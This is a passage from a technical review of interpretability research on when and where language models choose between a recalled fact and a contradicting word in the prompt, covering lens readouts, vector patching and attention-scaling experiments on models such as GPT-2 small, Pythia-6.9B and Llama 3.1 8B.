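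The tuned lens can show an answer before the model has computed it. On one prompt that Gurnee and colleagues tested, the model had to identify the planet Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers.

This happens because the translator can learn to compute part of what the later layers compute. In Pythia-6.9B, each A_l has about 16.8 million parameters, enough to associate traces of "Eiffel Tower" with "Paris". The translator might then put "Paris" ahead at layer 3 even if the model doesn't retrieve it until layer 15. Training the lens on the model's own output keeps it from adding facts the model lacks, but not from supplying facts before the model retrieves them.

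The Jacobian lens is also noisy in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the first third of the network contains little that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read what is there. One of their experiments suggests that both are partly true. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's starting vector with a blend of two countries' vectors. In the early layers, the resulting vector stayed between the two unblended versions, roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38 percent of the depth, it sat close to one country or the other. This measurement does not use the lens, so something in the model itself changes there. But the earliest vectors clearly carried information about the country, even though neither country's name ranked high in the lens's readout.

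Averaging creates another problem. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) notes that the Jacobian for a single context is the best linear description of a small change's effect there, but that it is unknown why averaging over later positions yields sensible words. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds that an average of Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. In the four open models it tested, the average differed from the individual Jacobians in how strongly it amplified changes.

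Suppose the later layers in the invented example add half of the second coordinate in some contexts and subtract half of it in an equal number of others. The average Jacobian is then the identity, so the lens gives a gap of 0 for the vector (0, 2), although the real gap is +1 or −1 in every prompt.

Ostrow and colleagues show what survives the averaging. For any direction v of length one, the size of the lens's response splits into three factors:

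‖J_l v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a change along v has on the final vectors, ρ_τ(v) is how steady that effect is from one later position to the next, and ρ_c(v) is how similar it is across contexts. Both ρ values lie between 0 and 1. A direction with a large effect still gets a weak response if the effect depends heavily on the context.

They tested this on an artificial task in which a hidden state sometimes appeared inverted, and a marker one token earlier showed when it did. An ideal predictor can always undo the inversion, but the average effect falls to zero when the state appears inverted half the time. In small transformers trained on the task, the Jacobian lens ranked the hidden states by how consistently they appeared, as the theory predicted.

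Copying in the running prompt probably relies on a signal of this kind. Induction heads use a record, stored at each token, of the token before it. This record affects the output only if that earlier token occurs again, so its effect varies greatly between texts, and averaging over general text may well remove most of it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a successor meant to reduce this problem, the J++-lens, which sorts vectors into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and combines the eight matrices using weights fitted on tasks with known intermediate steps. The result is still one matrix per layer. They also note that the published code for the original lens skips the first 16 positions of each text because early tokens have unusual statistics. In the running prompt, "Rome" falls within the first 16 tokens, so the lens would be reading a kind of position it was not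 fitted on. However, Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from skipping early tokens, so the effect is probably small.

### Early at one position, late at another

The available results mostly show that a better lens gives a modest gain at the last position and a large one elsewhere in the prompt. The case that the lens causes the flat curves would be strongest if a better lens separated the two answers much earlier at the last position.

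Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared the logit and Jacobian lenses on Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completes it with "Austin", and seems to work out "Texas" first. The table gives the median layer at which the state's name entered the top five words, over the 25 US prompts that the model answered correctly.

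| Position | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| City name ("Dallas") | 7 | 22 |
| Last position ("is") | 23 | 25 |

The better lens detected the right state 15 layers earlier than the other lens at the city name, but only 2 layers earlier at the last position. As a control, the researchers looked for a wrong state, such as California for Dallas, which never entered the top five at the city name with either lens. The early readings were therefore specific to the right state.

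They also tested the positions without a lens, by copying whole vectors from the same prompt about another city. Copying the vector at the city name changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25. Copying the vector at the last position did the reverse. In this task, the information that decided the answer reached the last position late, roughly when the logit lens indicated.

Gupta and colleagues' results suggest the same for Pythia-6.9B. Single-token factual answers first appeared near the top of the tuned lens's readout around layer 15 of 32, before the final layers but not early in the network.

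None of these prompts contained a false statement, so the timing may differ when the model can also copy. Still, the evidence suggests that the logit lens misses more at the subject and the counterfactual word than at the last position, where researchers usually trace Δ.

### What a readout of the Eiffel Tower prompt supports

Suppose the logit lens shows a near-zero gap between "Rome" and "Paris" at the final "in" after layer 3 of GPT-2 small, but "Rome" ends with the higher logit. Since layers only add to the vector, and at layer 3 it contains almost nothing along w_Rome − w_Paris, later components must have written almost all of the final gap at that position. The near-zero early gap is good evidence about where the model writes the difference between the two words, but weaker evidence about where it obtains the information behind that difference.

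The vector could still contain information about "Rome". That information could lie along a direction that has no effect on the output matrix's scores, or the vector could favour "Rome" and "Paris" equally over other words. One way to test this is to train a probe, a small classifier, to identify the false city from the layer-3 vectors of many prompts. The probe would have to succeed on subjects and sentence templates that were not in its training data. Success would show that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Failure would rule out only the kinds of encoding that the probe can detect.

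A flat gap at the last position also doesn't rule out relevant computation at other positions. In GPT-2 small, both words already have high logits at other positions after the first layer. In Zahedi and colleagues' prompts, "Texas" was readable at "Dallas" 16 layers before it was readable at the last position with the same lens.

The prompt and the weights together determine the answer before the first layer runs, so a flat gap also doesn't mean that the outcome is still open. The location of the deciding information can change from layer to layer. One could train a probe to predict from the layer-3 vectors which answer the model will give. The test would need equal numbers of both outcomes, because GPT-2 small nearly always gives the counterfactual answer, and a probe that always predicted it would score well without using the vectors.

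The opposite mistake is to take a high logit as evidence that later layers use the information. In Gemma, "Texas" was readable at both "Dallas" and the last position. Zahedi and colleagues replaced the part of the vector that stood for the state with the corresponding part for another state. The model gave the new state's capital in 92 percent of pairs when they made this swap at the city name, but in at most 8 percent when they made it at the last position.

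When the model was asked for a word's opposite or its French translation, replacing the word's direction almost never changed the answer with either lens. Copying the whole vector from a prompt with the new word changed it at least 80 percent of the time. The vector therefore held what the model needed, but neither lens gave the right direction for changing it. Names were easier to edit than words with many meanings, possibly because a name has a more consistent effect across contexts. Because an edit along a lens's direction can fail even at a position that matters, copying the whole vector is a useful check.

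The table lists stronger claims about layer 3 of the running prompt and a test for each.

| Claim | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The last position already contains "Rome" | Train a probe on last-position vectors to name the false city | It succeeds on new subjects and templates |
| The last position already determines the answer | Copy its vector into a run that gives a different answer | The answer follows the copied vector |
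| The model still needs the vector at "Rome" | Copy in the vector at the same position from a prompt that says "London" | The answer changes to "London" |
| Later positions have already taken what they need from "Rome" | Block attention to "Rome" in every layer after layer 3 | The answer stays the same |
| The model uses "Paris" at the subject position | Replace the "Paris" part of the vectors there with that of another city | The logit of "Paris" falls at the output |

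Copying a vector at one position can give a misleading null result if other positions already contain the same information. In the running prompt, the full stop and the second "Eiffel Tower" come after "Rome" and can attend to it. If copying "London" into the counterfactual position has no effect from some layer onwards, the information has moved, but perhaps only to one of these tokens. Copying the vector at the final "in" as well would show whether the information has reached that position.

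Even a complete set of such tests would leave part of the mechanism unexplained. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes methods that find which variables a model holds from methods that find how it computes them, and puts the Jacobian lens in the first group. A lens and a patch together might establish that the model uses "Paris" at the subject position after layer 3. Finding which MLP or head put it there would require removing those components and checking whether "Paris" disappears.

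## Whether the two answers separate only in the later layers

Ortu and colleagues concluded that recall and copying compete "in late, but not early layers". Most later studies agree, but they do not all measure the same thing. "Late" can stand for three different claims:

- The winner becomes *readable* late. A readout such as the logit lens cannot tell whether "Rome" or "Paris" is ahead until the later layers.
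- The model *writes* the scores late. The blocks that add the final gap to the last position are in the later layers.
- The model *settles* the outcome late. It works out which answer to give only in the later layers.

We can test whether the answer is settled at a given layer by copying the last position's vector at that layer from a run where the model outputs "Rome" into one where it outputs "Paris". If the output changes to "Rome", the vector already carried the choice at that layer.

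The outcome can be settled before the two answers' scores separate. Suppose that in a 32-layer model, a head in layer 12 writes a signal at the last position that amounts to "follow the prompt", and a head in layer 24 reads the signal and copies "Rome". The gap Δ stays at zero until layer 24, when the model writes the scores and the winner becomes readable. But copying the vector would switch the answer from layer 12 onwards, so the outcome is already settled at that layer.

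With the plain logit lens, saying that an answer is readable at the last position is nearly the same as saying that the model has written it there, because the lens decodes the running total of what the blocks have written. A tuned lens or a trained probe can separate the two, since it may detect the winning answer before the model has written it into the scores.

### Three models compared by depth

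Dotsinski and colleagues traced the "Redefine" prompts through three models. The last column gives the share of layers that come before the change.

| Model | Layers | What happens | From about layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | Blocks contribute clearly to Δ | 5 | 42% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | Layers have a larger effect on each answer's logit | 17 | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Each answer's logit starts to rise | 15 | 47% |
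| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Blocks contribute to Δ | 23 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | One layer adds about half of each final logit | 31 (the last) | 97% |

The rows measure two different quantities. GPT-2's 42 percent and Llama's 72 percent are comparable because both describe the gap between the two logits. Pythia's 53 percent describes the two logits separately, so it is more comparable with Llama's 47 percent. By that measure, the two larger models start at a similar depth. The main difference is that Pythia's early layers have a small effect on the logits, while Llama's have almost none.

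"Late" is also a loose term for GPT-2 small, where it covers seven of the twelve layers. Three models that differ in size, training data and family are too few to show that the separation moves to deeper layers as models improve.

### The quiet early layers of Llama 3.1 8B

In Llama, both logits stay flat for the first 15 layers, rise slowly until about layer 20 and then climb much as they do in Pythia. The blocks contribute little to Δ before layer 23, so the two answers' logits probably rise together for about eight layers. The model may first raise the logits of all words of the right kind, such as the names of companies, and raise one above the others later.

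Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that the early layers appear to show little signal because the logit lens is unreliable in larger models. They add that this would not explain the contrast with Pythia-6.9B, which is almost as large. Size may be the wrong variable, since Belrose and colleagues found that the lens also failed in OPT 125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small. Whether the lens works seems to depend at least partly on the model family.

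Another suggested explanation for the flat early layers is that many attention heads in Llama each contribute a little to the choice of answer. Only one head, L27H20, clearly favoured the counterfactual answer. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured recall, raised the share of recalled answers from 15 percent to at most 22 percent. This is reasonable evidence that the choice in Llama does not depend on just a few heads, but it does not explain the flat early layers. A block's contribution is the sum over its heads, so many small contributions in the same direction would still show up in the total.

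Dotsinski and colleagues also suggest that the models may have an early mechanism that is more resistant to repetition and that their method cannot detect. They note that rewording the prompt as a question changed Llama's early readouts less than the other models'. However, Llama's early readouts were already close to zero, so they had little room to fall.

The jump in the last layer is harder to interpret. Dotsinski and colleagues say it could indicate a process specific to the model. A simpler possibility is that the vector's length changes. Their formula for the lens multiplies the vector by the output matrix without normalizing it first. If they computed the scores that way, a last layer that doubled the vector's length without changing its direction would double every logit. The jump also appears in both answers, and any part they share cancels in Δ. So even if half of the final logits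 come from the last layer, that doesn't mean half of the competition happens there. The last layer probably does play some part in the competition, because it contains L31H14, one of the two heads that most favour recall.

### Why raw scores and probabilities can both mislead

The softmax check by Wiegman and colleagues shows that the late rise in Ortu and colleagues' GPT-2 graphs is not just a uniform increase in every token's logit. If every logit rose by 14 between layers 4 and 10, for example, the raw curves for "Rome" and "Paris" would climb steeply, but neither answer would become more likely.

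Probabilities are also biased, because they make the answers seem to separate later than they do. If "Rome" has a probability of 0.00003 and "Paris" 0.00001 at layer 4, and these rise to 0.6 and 0.2 at layer 10, the odds are three to one at both layers and Δ is 1.1 at both. But on a graph with a linear scale, both probabilities at layer 4 look like zero, so the answers seem to separate only when they become likely enough to see. This matters little for GPT-2 small, because the blocks' contributions to Δ, which do not have this bias, are also close to zero in layers 0 to 4.

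### The same trace in 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues avoided both problems by tracing the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, which equals the logit gap Δ. They applied the plain logit lens to 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Their prompts followed Yu and colleagues' format, which names a false capital, such as London for Poland, before asking for the capital. For each model they averaged the gap over 500 prompts in each of four conditions. The false statement was either asserted or negated ("is not London"), and the question followed it either directly or after 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells.

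In every family, the answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. This result is more convincing because the changes in conditions also affected which answer won, so late separation isn't limited to prompts on which copying wins. In Pythia-2.8B, adding the prose raised the share of counterfactual answers from 29 to 93 percent. In Pythia-12B, negating the statement lowered that share by 42 percentage points when there was no prose in between.

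Averaging may make the separation look later than it is in individual prompts. If "London" leads by 4 on half the prompts and "Warsaw" leads by 4 on the other half, the average gap is zero, although every prompt has a clear leader. Grouping the prompts by the model's final answer before averaging would solve this. The trace also scores only the first token of each city. San José and San Salvador can share that token, in which case the gap between them is zero at every layer.

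The trace supports late writing at the last position. However, it uses the plain lens, so for the reasons given in the previous section it cannot show that the early layers hold no sign of the winner. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that their result fits causal tracing by Meng and colleagues, who found that attention in later layers brings the fact to the last position. Meng and colleagues used prompts without a false statement, so their work offers little evidence about when a model chooses between two answers.

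### False demonstrations and the critical layer

Earlier work found late separation and tested it by removing components. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, followed by a new item. In some prompts every example was mislabeled, with the same wrong label for all items of a class. The researchers used the logit lens to read the model's classification at every layer.

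In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and incorrect examples. It diverged around the *critical layer*, defined as the layer where the difference in accuracy first reached half its final size. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with incorrect ones, so stopping the model early gave better answers when the examples were incorrect than running all its layers.

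GPT-J's curves separated between layers 13 and 14 of 28, and Llama-2-7B's between layers 13 and 17 of 32. Pythia-6.9B's separated at layer 9, 28 percent of the way through. In the "Redefine" traces, the change in the same model came at about layer 17. The tasks and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that the depth of separation isn't fixed for a given model.

Work with images suggests the same. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) decodes the intermediate predictions of models given a picture of an object in the wrong colour. When the question was about most objects of that kind, the usual colour gained probability in the middle to late layers, and the pictured colour overtook it in the final ones. When the question was about "this" object, the pictured colour was already more probable by the middle layers.

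To find what caused the fall in accuracy, Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of the late attention heads, the late MLPs or both to zero. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets when the examples had wrong labels, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Zeroed after layer | Full model | Without late heads | Without late MLPs | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 30 | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
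| GPT-J | 16 | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, while removing the late MLPs recovered almost nothing. The effect was smaller in GPT-2 XL and absent in GPT-NeoX. This is causal evidence that late attention produces the wrong answer, at least in GPT-J.

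Removing the component that writes an answer doesn't show whether that component determined the answer or an earlier layer did. In a hypothetical 32-layer model, removing the copying head in layer 24 would restore the recalled answer, "Paris", even if the signal to copy had been present since layer 12.

### When the choice reaches the last position

No one seems to have published a study that copies the last position's vector, layer by layer, between "Redefine" runs with different answers. No one seems to have traced these prompts with a tuned lens either, although Dotsinski and colleagues proposed in 2025 to do so for Llama. The closest experiments use other kinds of conflict.

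In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to follow an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. Two prompts could then contain the same false statement and question but require different answers. The researchers ran both prompts and copied the outputs of the attention blocks at the last position from one run into the other. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in both directions.

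The counterfactual answer still had a low probability until after layer 24. Minder and colleagues measured this without the logit lens, by feeding the intermediate vector back into the model in a separate run and having it output the token the vector represented. In their interpretation, layers 12 to 16 record which source to follow, and later layers, especially layer 24, fetch the corresponding answer. This agrees well with the traces by Dotsinski and colleagues, in which Llama's blocks start to affect Δ at about layer 23. The flat part of the traces before that may well include the layers that determine which source the model follows.

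The agreement is limited because the "Redefine" prompts contain no instruction to ignore or follow the context. An explicit instruction might let a model settle on an answer early instead of through a late contest between scores. Minder and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the instruction and setting a single coordinate of the layer-16 vector by hand. Depending on how they set it, the fine-tuned model could give either the recalled or the counterfactual answer for 83 percent of the pairs, compared with 73 percent for the instruction-following model without fine-tuning. The base model could do so for none, unless the prompt also contained worked examples. Dotsinski and colleagues traced the base model, so it remains a conjecture that the answer would be settled early in their case.

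Trained probes give some evidence that the model chooses between the two answers before their scores separate. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) reports probes on Llama3-8B, the preceding version. The signal that the context contradicts the model's memory peaked at layers 13 and 14. Probes that predicted which source the model would use improved gradually from the first layer to layer 16. This is the depth at which Minder and colleagues could switch the answer, and it is well before the layers that separate the scores. But the probes may have succeeded partly by recognizing facts that the model remembers especially well, which would help predict the source it uses without showing how it chooses.

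*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a study of outdated facts, found a later change in the base Llama model. It used questions about who holds a post, such as head of state, in cases where the model had learned both the old and new holders but preferred the old one. Adding a date to the question often brought out the newer name. The researchers copied the last position's vector from the dated question into the undated one, one layer at a time. In Llama, this worked best in layers 23 to 31, where it changed the answer in up to 82 percent of cases.

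Success in the final layers is expected, since the vector there is almost the output. It is more informative that the high success rates begin at layer 23, which again matches the depth at which the "Redefine" answers separate. For this kind of conflict, the model seems to determine the outcome at the last position about as late as it writes the scores. However, neither name was in the prompt, so the model could not have copied either one.

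Hossain and colleagues also tried adding a fixed vector, the average change that a date produces at the most effective layer. Adding it at an early layer instead changed at least as many answers, although copying the last position's vector at early layers had changed almost none. Evidently, the early vectors at that position do not yet contain what decides the answer in a normal run, but the later layers will use it if it is added there. An early intervention that works therefore does not prove that the answer is normally decided early.

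### Early effects at the subject and the false word

All these experiments concern the last position. In models that accept both text and images, there is good evidence that early layers at the subject position influence the outcome. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave such models a false written statement, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked a question that either named the tower or showed a picture of it. Gemma-3-12B gave the recalled country for 2 percent of buildings when the question named them and for 83 percent when it showed them. That was the largest difference in the study, and the bigger Gemma-3-27B showed hardly any difference.

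Paraselli and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, because a model needs more layers to recognize a picture than a name. To test this, they stopped the name in the question from attending to the false statement, first in layer 0 alone and then in more and more layers. This shifted the models strongly towards the recalled answer. The shift was often largest when the block reached the middle layers, and extending the block further tended to reduce it slightly.

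When they repeated the experiment but restored the MLP outputs at the name to their values from a normal run, most of the shift disappeared. Early attention to the false statement therefore seems to influence the answer by keeping the MLPs at the name from retrieving the fact. With pictures, the same blocking had little effect, presumably because the model recognized the building too late for the false statement to interfere.

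In their last test, Paraselli and colleagues took the picture's vectors from a later layer of a run without a false statement and inserted them at the first layer, so the picture was already partly processed when the run began. The share of recalled answers fell and eventually came close to the share for names. This is stronger evidence than any readout that the early layers can determine which answer the model gives. It is also compatible with the answer being written late, since attention may carry the result from the subject to the last position much later. In the "Redefine" prompts, the second "Eiffel Tower" comes after "Rome" and could be influenced in the same way, but Paraselli and colleagues did not test text-only models.

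Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) found an effect in an early layer at the counterfactual position of text-only models in *To Copy or Not to Copy*. They calculated the difference between a model's average vectors for contexts irrelevant to the question and for contexts that stated a false answer. Adding 30 times this difference at the false word in layer 6 of Gemma2-2B raised the share of recalled answers from almost zero to 66 percent on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Adding it at the last position reduced copying but did not bring back the recalled answer.

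Farahani and colleagues go further than their result allows when they conclude that the last position is too late because the model has already accepted the context. In prompts where the model normally recalled the fact, a push in the opposite direction at the last position made it copy, so the outcome could still change there. The failure to restore recall may have come from the size of the push, which sharply reduced the fluency of the output. The prompts also told the models to copy the answer from the context whenever it was present, which could have made them commit to copying early.

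## What changing attention to the subject or to the counterfactual word does

If L10H7 and L11H10 help "Paris" by lowering the score of "Rome", making them attend more to "Rome" should produce more recalled answers. Attention scaling can test this prediction, which readouts of a normal run can't do. Similar interventions can show whether a model needs its attention to the subject, the Eiffel Tower, to recall "Paris". Researchers have done much less of that work on prompts that contain a false answer.

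### Strengthening attention to the false word

Ortu and colleagues multiplied the last position's attention to the counterfactual word by 5 in two GPT-2 small heads, L10H7 and L11H10, which raised the share of recalled answers from 4 to about 50 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8 raised it from 30 to about 50 percent. The intervention changes one attention weight per head, so in GPT-2 small it alters two of the 33,264 attention weights they count in the whole model.

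More attention to the false word helps the true one because the two GPT-2 heads already lower the false word's logit, and scaling their attention to it multiplies that effect. In a normal run, each head adds about −1.1 to the logit of "Rome". If nearly all of that comes from attending to "Rome", α = 5 turns −1.1 into about −5.5, which lowers the logit by a further 4.4 per head. This first-order estimate assumes that the heads' original attention weights and the outputs of all later components stay the same.

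The same reasoning gives a rough prediction for other values of α. Write −c for the two heads' combined contribution to the logit gap Δ in a normal run. To first order, the gap after scaling is

Δ(α) ≈ Δ(1) − (α − 1)c

and the two answers tie at α = 1 + Δ(1)/c. The estimates given earlier for the two heads, −0.9 and −1.05, put c at about 1.95. Doubling the attention should then overturn any lead for "Rome" of up to about 2, and α = 5 should overturn leads of up to 7.8.

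Campregher and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small with a wider range of factors. The table sets their counts beside the first-order prediction.

| α | Largest lead for "Rome" that should be overturned | Recalled answers in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (the lead grows by 2.0) | 65 |
| 1 | none | 412 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 193 | 70 |

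The steady rise from α = 0 to α = 5 is good causal evidence that these attention weights affect the answer. The count at α = 0 matches the 0.65 percent that Ortu and colleagues reported after removing both heads. Either they removed the heads in this way, or almost all the heads' effect on these answers comes from attending to the false word.

The prediction fails from α = 5 to α = 10. A lead of 17.6 should be enough for nearly every prompt, yet recalled answers increase by only 2.4 percentage points. Ortu and colleagues picked 5 as the best of the four factors they tried, while Campregher and colleagues found 10 slightly better, so the disagreement is minor. At α = 100, the model almost never gives the true answer. The two heads' output is then so large that it overwhelms the rest of the residual stream, and the model mostly produces words other than the two answers.

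In Campregher and colleagues' comparison, changing randomly chosen heads mostly left the copied answer in place up to α = 10, so general damage is an unlikely cause of the rise. The best α also depends on how strongly the prompt encourages copying. When they changed the first sentence to the form "Consider the Eiffel Tower. It is in Rome." and kept the second as it was, recalled answers rose from 2,186 to 7,651 at α = 5, then fell to 5,427 at α = 10. When both sentences had the "Consider" form, the model recalled only 45 answers without scaling, 2,896 at α = 5 and 4,481 at α = 10. The formula for the tie predicts this, since a larger initial lead needs a larger α.

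Wiegman and colleagues found synergy when they strengthened several fact-favouring heads together, but this doesn't require the heads to influence one another. Suppose "Rome" leads by 6 logits and scaling either head alone reduces the lead by 4. Neither change alters the answer, but together they reduce the lead by 8, which does. The number of changed answers can therefore jump even when the effects on the logits only add up.

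### Where the lost copies go

Scaling can stop the model from copying "Rome" without making it output "Paris". Dotsinski and colleagues ran the GPT-2 experiment on their filtered "Redefine" prompts and on a second set that replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They call the intervention "ablation", which usually means removal, but they used α = 5, which strengthens the heads' attention to the false word.

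| Prompts | α | Recalled | Counterfactual | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence (6,098) | 1 | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence (6,098) | 5 | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question (4,329) | 1 | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question (4,329) | 5 | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

With the repeated sentence, the model gave 2,617 fewer counterfactual answers and 2,418 more recalled ones, so recalled answers replaced nearly all the lost counterfactual ones. With the question, it gave 1,996 fewer counterfactual answers but only 593 more recalled ones, and the other 1,403 prompts got a third answer. These are net changes, so some prompts that originally got the recalled answer may have lost it.

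Dotsinski and colleagues report that scaling raised the share of recalled answers on the question prompts from 49.8 to 94 percent, and they note the large number of third answers. The 94 percent counts only the 2,926 prompts that still got one of the two answers. Out of all 4,329 prompts, the share is 64 percent. The zeros in the table are there because Dotsinski and colleagues kept only prompts on which the unmodified model gave one of the two answers, so any intervention can only add third answers.

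They take the third answers as support for the idea that the heads suppress copying and do not promote recall. The question prompts may have produced so many third answers because the change was so large. The average scores of the two answers were almost equal there before scaling, so a much smaller α would have put the true word ahead in many of them. A larger α pushes "Rome" further down without helping "Paris", and it can harm "Paris" if the heads also lower words similar to the one they suppress. On the earlier estimate, L10H7 lowers the recalled answer by about 0.2 in a normal run, which would become about 1.0 at α = 5. A word such as "The" could also start a sensible reply after "Answer:", so "Paris" has more plausible alternatives there than after "The Eiffel Tower is in".

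Third answers are also common when the subject's name doesn't contain the true answer. Campregher and colleagues split the GPT-2 prompts into 6,229 whose subject contains the true answer, as "Microsoft Office" does, and 3,771 whose subject does not. At α = 10, the model gave the true answer for 71 percent of the first group but only 23 percent of the second. For the second group, it gave a third answer 45 percent of the time and copied the false word 32 percent of the time. About five in six recalled answers at α = 10 therefore came from prompts whose subject contained the true answer. Pythia-6.9B did better than GPT-2 on prompts whose subject didn't contain the answer, where scaling raised its share of true answers from about 30 to about 40 percent.

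The first-order calculation, which used one average value of c, does not account for the copies that survive at α = 10. If L10H7 and L11H10 attend almost not at all to the false word in a given prompt, their attention to it is still very small after being multiplied by 10. So c probably varies a lot between prompts.

Other results from Dotsinski and colleagues fit this. They replaced "Redefine" with other opening words and scaled the same two heads by 5. Among prompts that got either the recalled or the copied answer, the share with the recalled answer ranged from 31 percent with "Review" to 50 percent with "Validate", compared with 2 to 6 percent without scaling. When they sorted the original GPT-2 prompts by topic, recalled answers outnumbered copies after scaling in only three categories, which cover vehicles, computers and telecommunications. In the first two, the subject often contains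 the true answer.

On 228 prompts from MQuAKE, a dataset built to test edits to a model's knowledge, scaling had little effect in most categories, and in "People and Society" the number of copied answers rose. The sample is too small to say much about any one category. A head that suppresses copying in general can still be a poor way to obtain true answers, because the result depends on how strongly the head attends to the false word and which word ranks next.

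### Why the same change does little in Llama

Dotsinski and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, neither scaling L28H15 and L31H14 by 5 nor switching off the copying head L27H20 moved the recalled share far from its original 15 percent. If a head contributes only −0.1 to Δ, scaling it by 5 would take just a further 0.4 off the lead for "Rome", compared with about 4 for each of the two heads in GPT-2 small. Later heads could have made up for the loss of L27H20, since four more layers follow it, but this doesn't explain the result for L31H14, which is in the last layer and has only one MLP after it. It is more likely that many heads in Llama each contribute a little, or that direct logit attribution picked the wrong heads. Scaling a larger group of heads, chosen by its causal effect, would help distinguish these two explanations.

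### Blocking attention to the subject when nothing conflicts

To find out at which layers a model uses the subject, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject's tokens, using CounterFact sentences with no false statement before them. They blocked it across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, moved this window through the network, and recorded how much the probability of the model's answer fell.

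Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. This order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the sentence. So attention to the subject matters a great deal for ordinary recall, but mainly after the relation has arrived at the last position.

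A further test by Geva and colleagues fits this timing. They fed later attention blocks the subject's vectors from early layers, before the MLPs had added much information about the subject. The blocks then produced the final answer as their top token up to 50 percent less often. Stronger attention to the subject in an early layer would probably do little, because the vector there doesn't yet contain the information the head needs.

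Blocking attention also doesn't stop all information from getting through. In GPT-2 XL, the share of queries on which at least one attention block's top token was the model's answer fell from 68.2 to 30.2 percent when the last position couldn't attend to the subject. It was still 32.9 percent when that position could attend only to itself, most likely because information about the subject had already reached it in layers that were not blocked. Geva and colleagues block a range of layers instead of a single one because of this leakage.

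A counterfactual prompt has even more routes. Blocking attention to only the second mention of the tower would leave both the first mention and the "in" before "Rome" available.

### Blocking the subject when the prompt contains an answer

Attention to the subject seems to matter much less once the prompt states the answer. In *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2 (2.7B) on 1,209 factual prompts. They ran each prompt once alone and once after a short passage, written by GPT-4, that contained the answer.

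| Measure | LLaMA-2 | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the answer's probability when the subject is blocked, no passage | 20% | 25% |
| The same, with the passage | under 5% | under 5% |
| Reduction in the subject's effect in causal tracing once the passage is added | about 10-fold | about 35-fold |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the models take a "shortcut" by reading the answer from the passage and barely use their memory. The result shows that the models could answer without the subject, but not that they had stopped recalling the fact. Recall and copying both supported "Paris", so if either alone were enough to make it very likely, blocking one would change little even if both were active. *From RAGs to rich parameters*, a longer study that uses the same methods, adds that the passages were short and well formed and contained the answer only once, unlike much of what a real search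 returns.

A false statement removes this ambiguity, because recall and copying then support different words. Jin and colleagues ran that experiment on GPT-2 XL and found the same pattern in GPT-J. Their prompts stated a false capital, such as Rome for France, and then asked for the real one. They separated the prompts where the model gave the recalled answer from those where it gave the counterfactual one, then blocked attention from the last position to one part of the prompt at a time, in windows of nine layers.

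In the early to middle layers, blocking attention to the relation in the question lowered the probability of the model's answer. Somewhat later, blocking attention to the country's name in the question did too. In the middle to late layers, the important parts of the prompt were in the false statement. On prompts where the model recalled the true capital, blocking attention to the country's name in that statement lowered the probability of the true answer, and blocking attention to the false capital raised it. So recall relies on attention to the subject even when the prompt contains a false answer.

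The model can retrieve the true capital from the sentence that gives the false one because the first "France" comes before "Rome" and can't attend to it. Its vector is therefore the same as it would be without the false capital. The second "France" comes after "Rome", and Paraselli and colleagues' experiments on models that accept images, described in the previous section, suggest that attention to a false statement can disrupt recall at a later mention of the subject. The first mention may therefore be the more reliable source, though Jin and colleagues found that the model takes some of its knowledge from the second mention as well.

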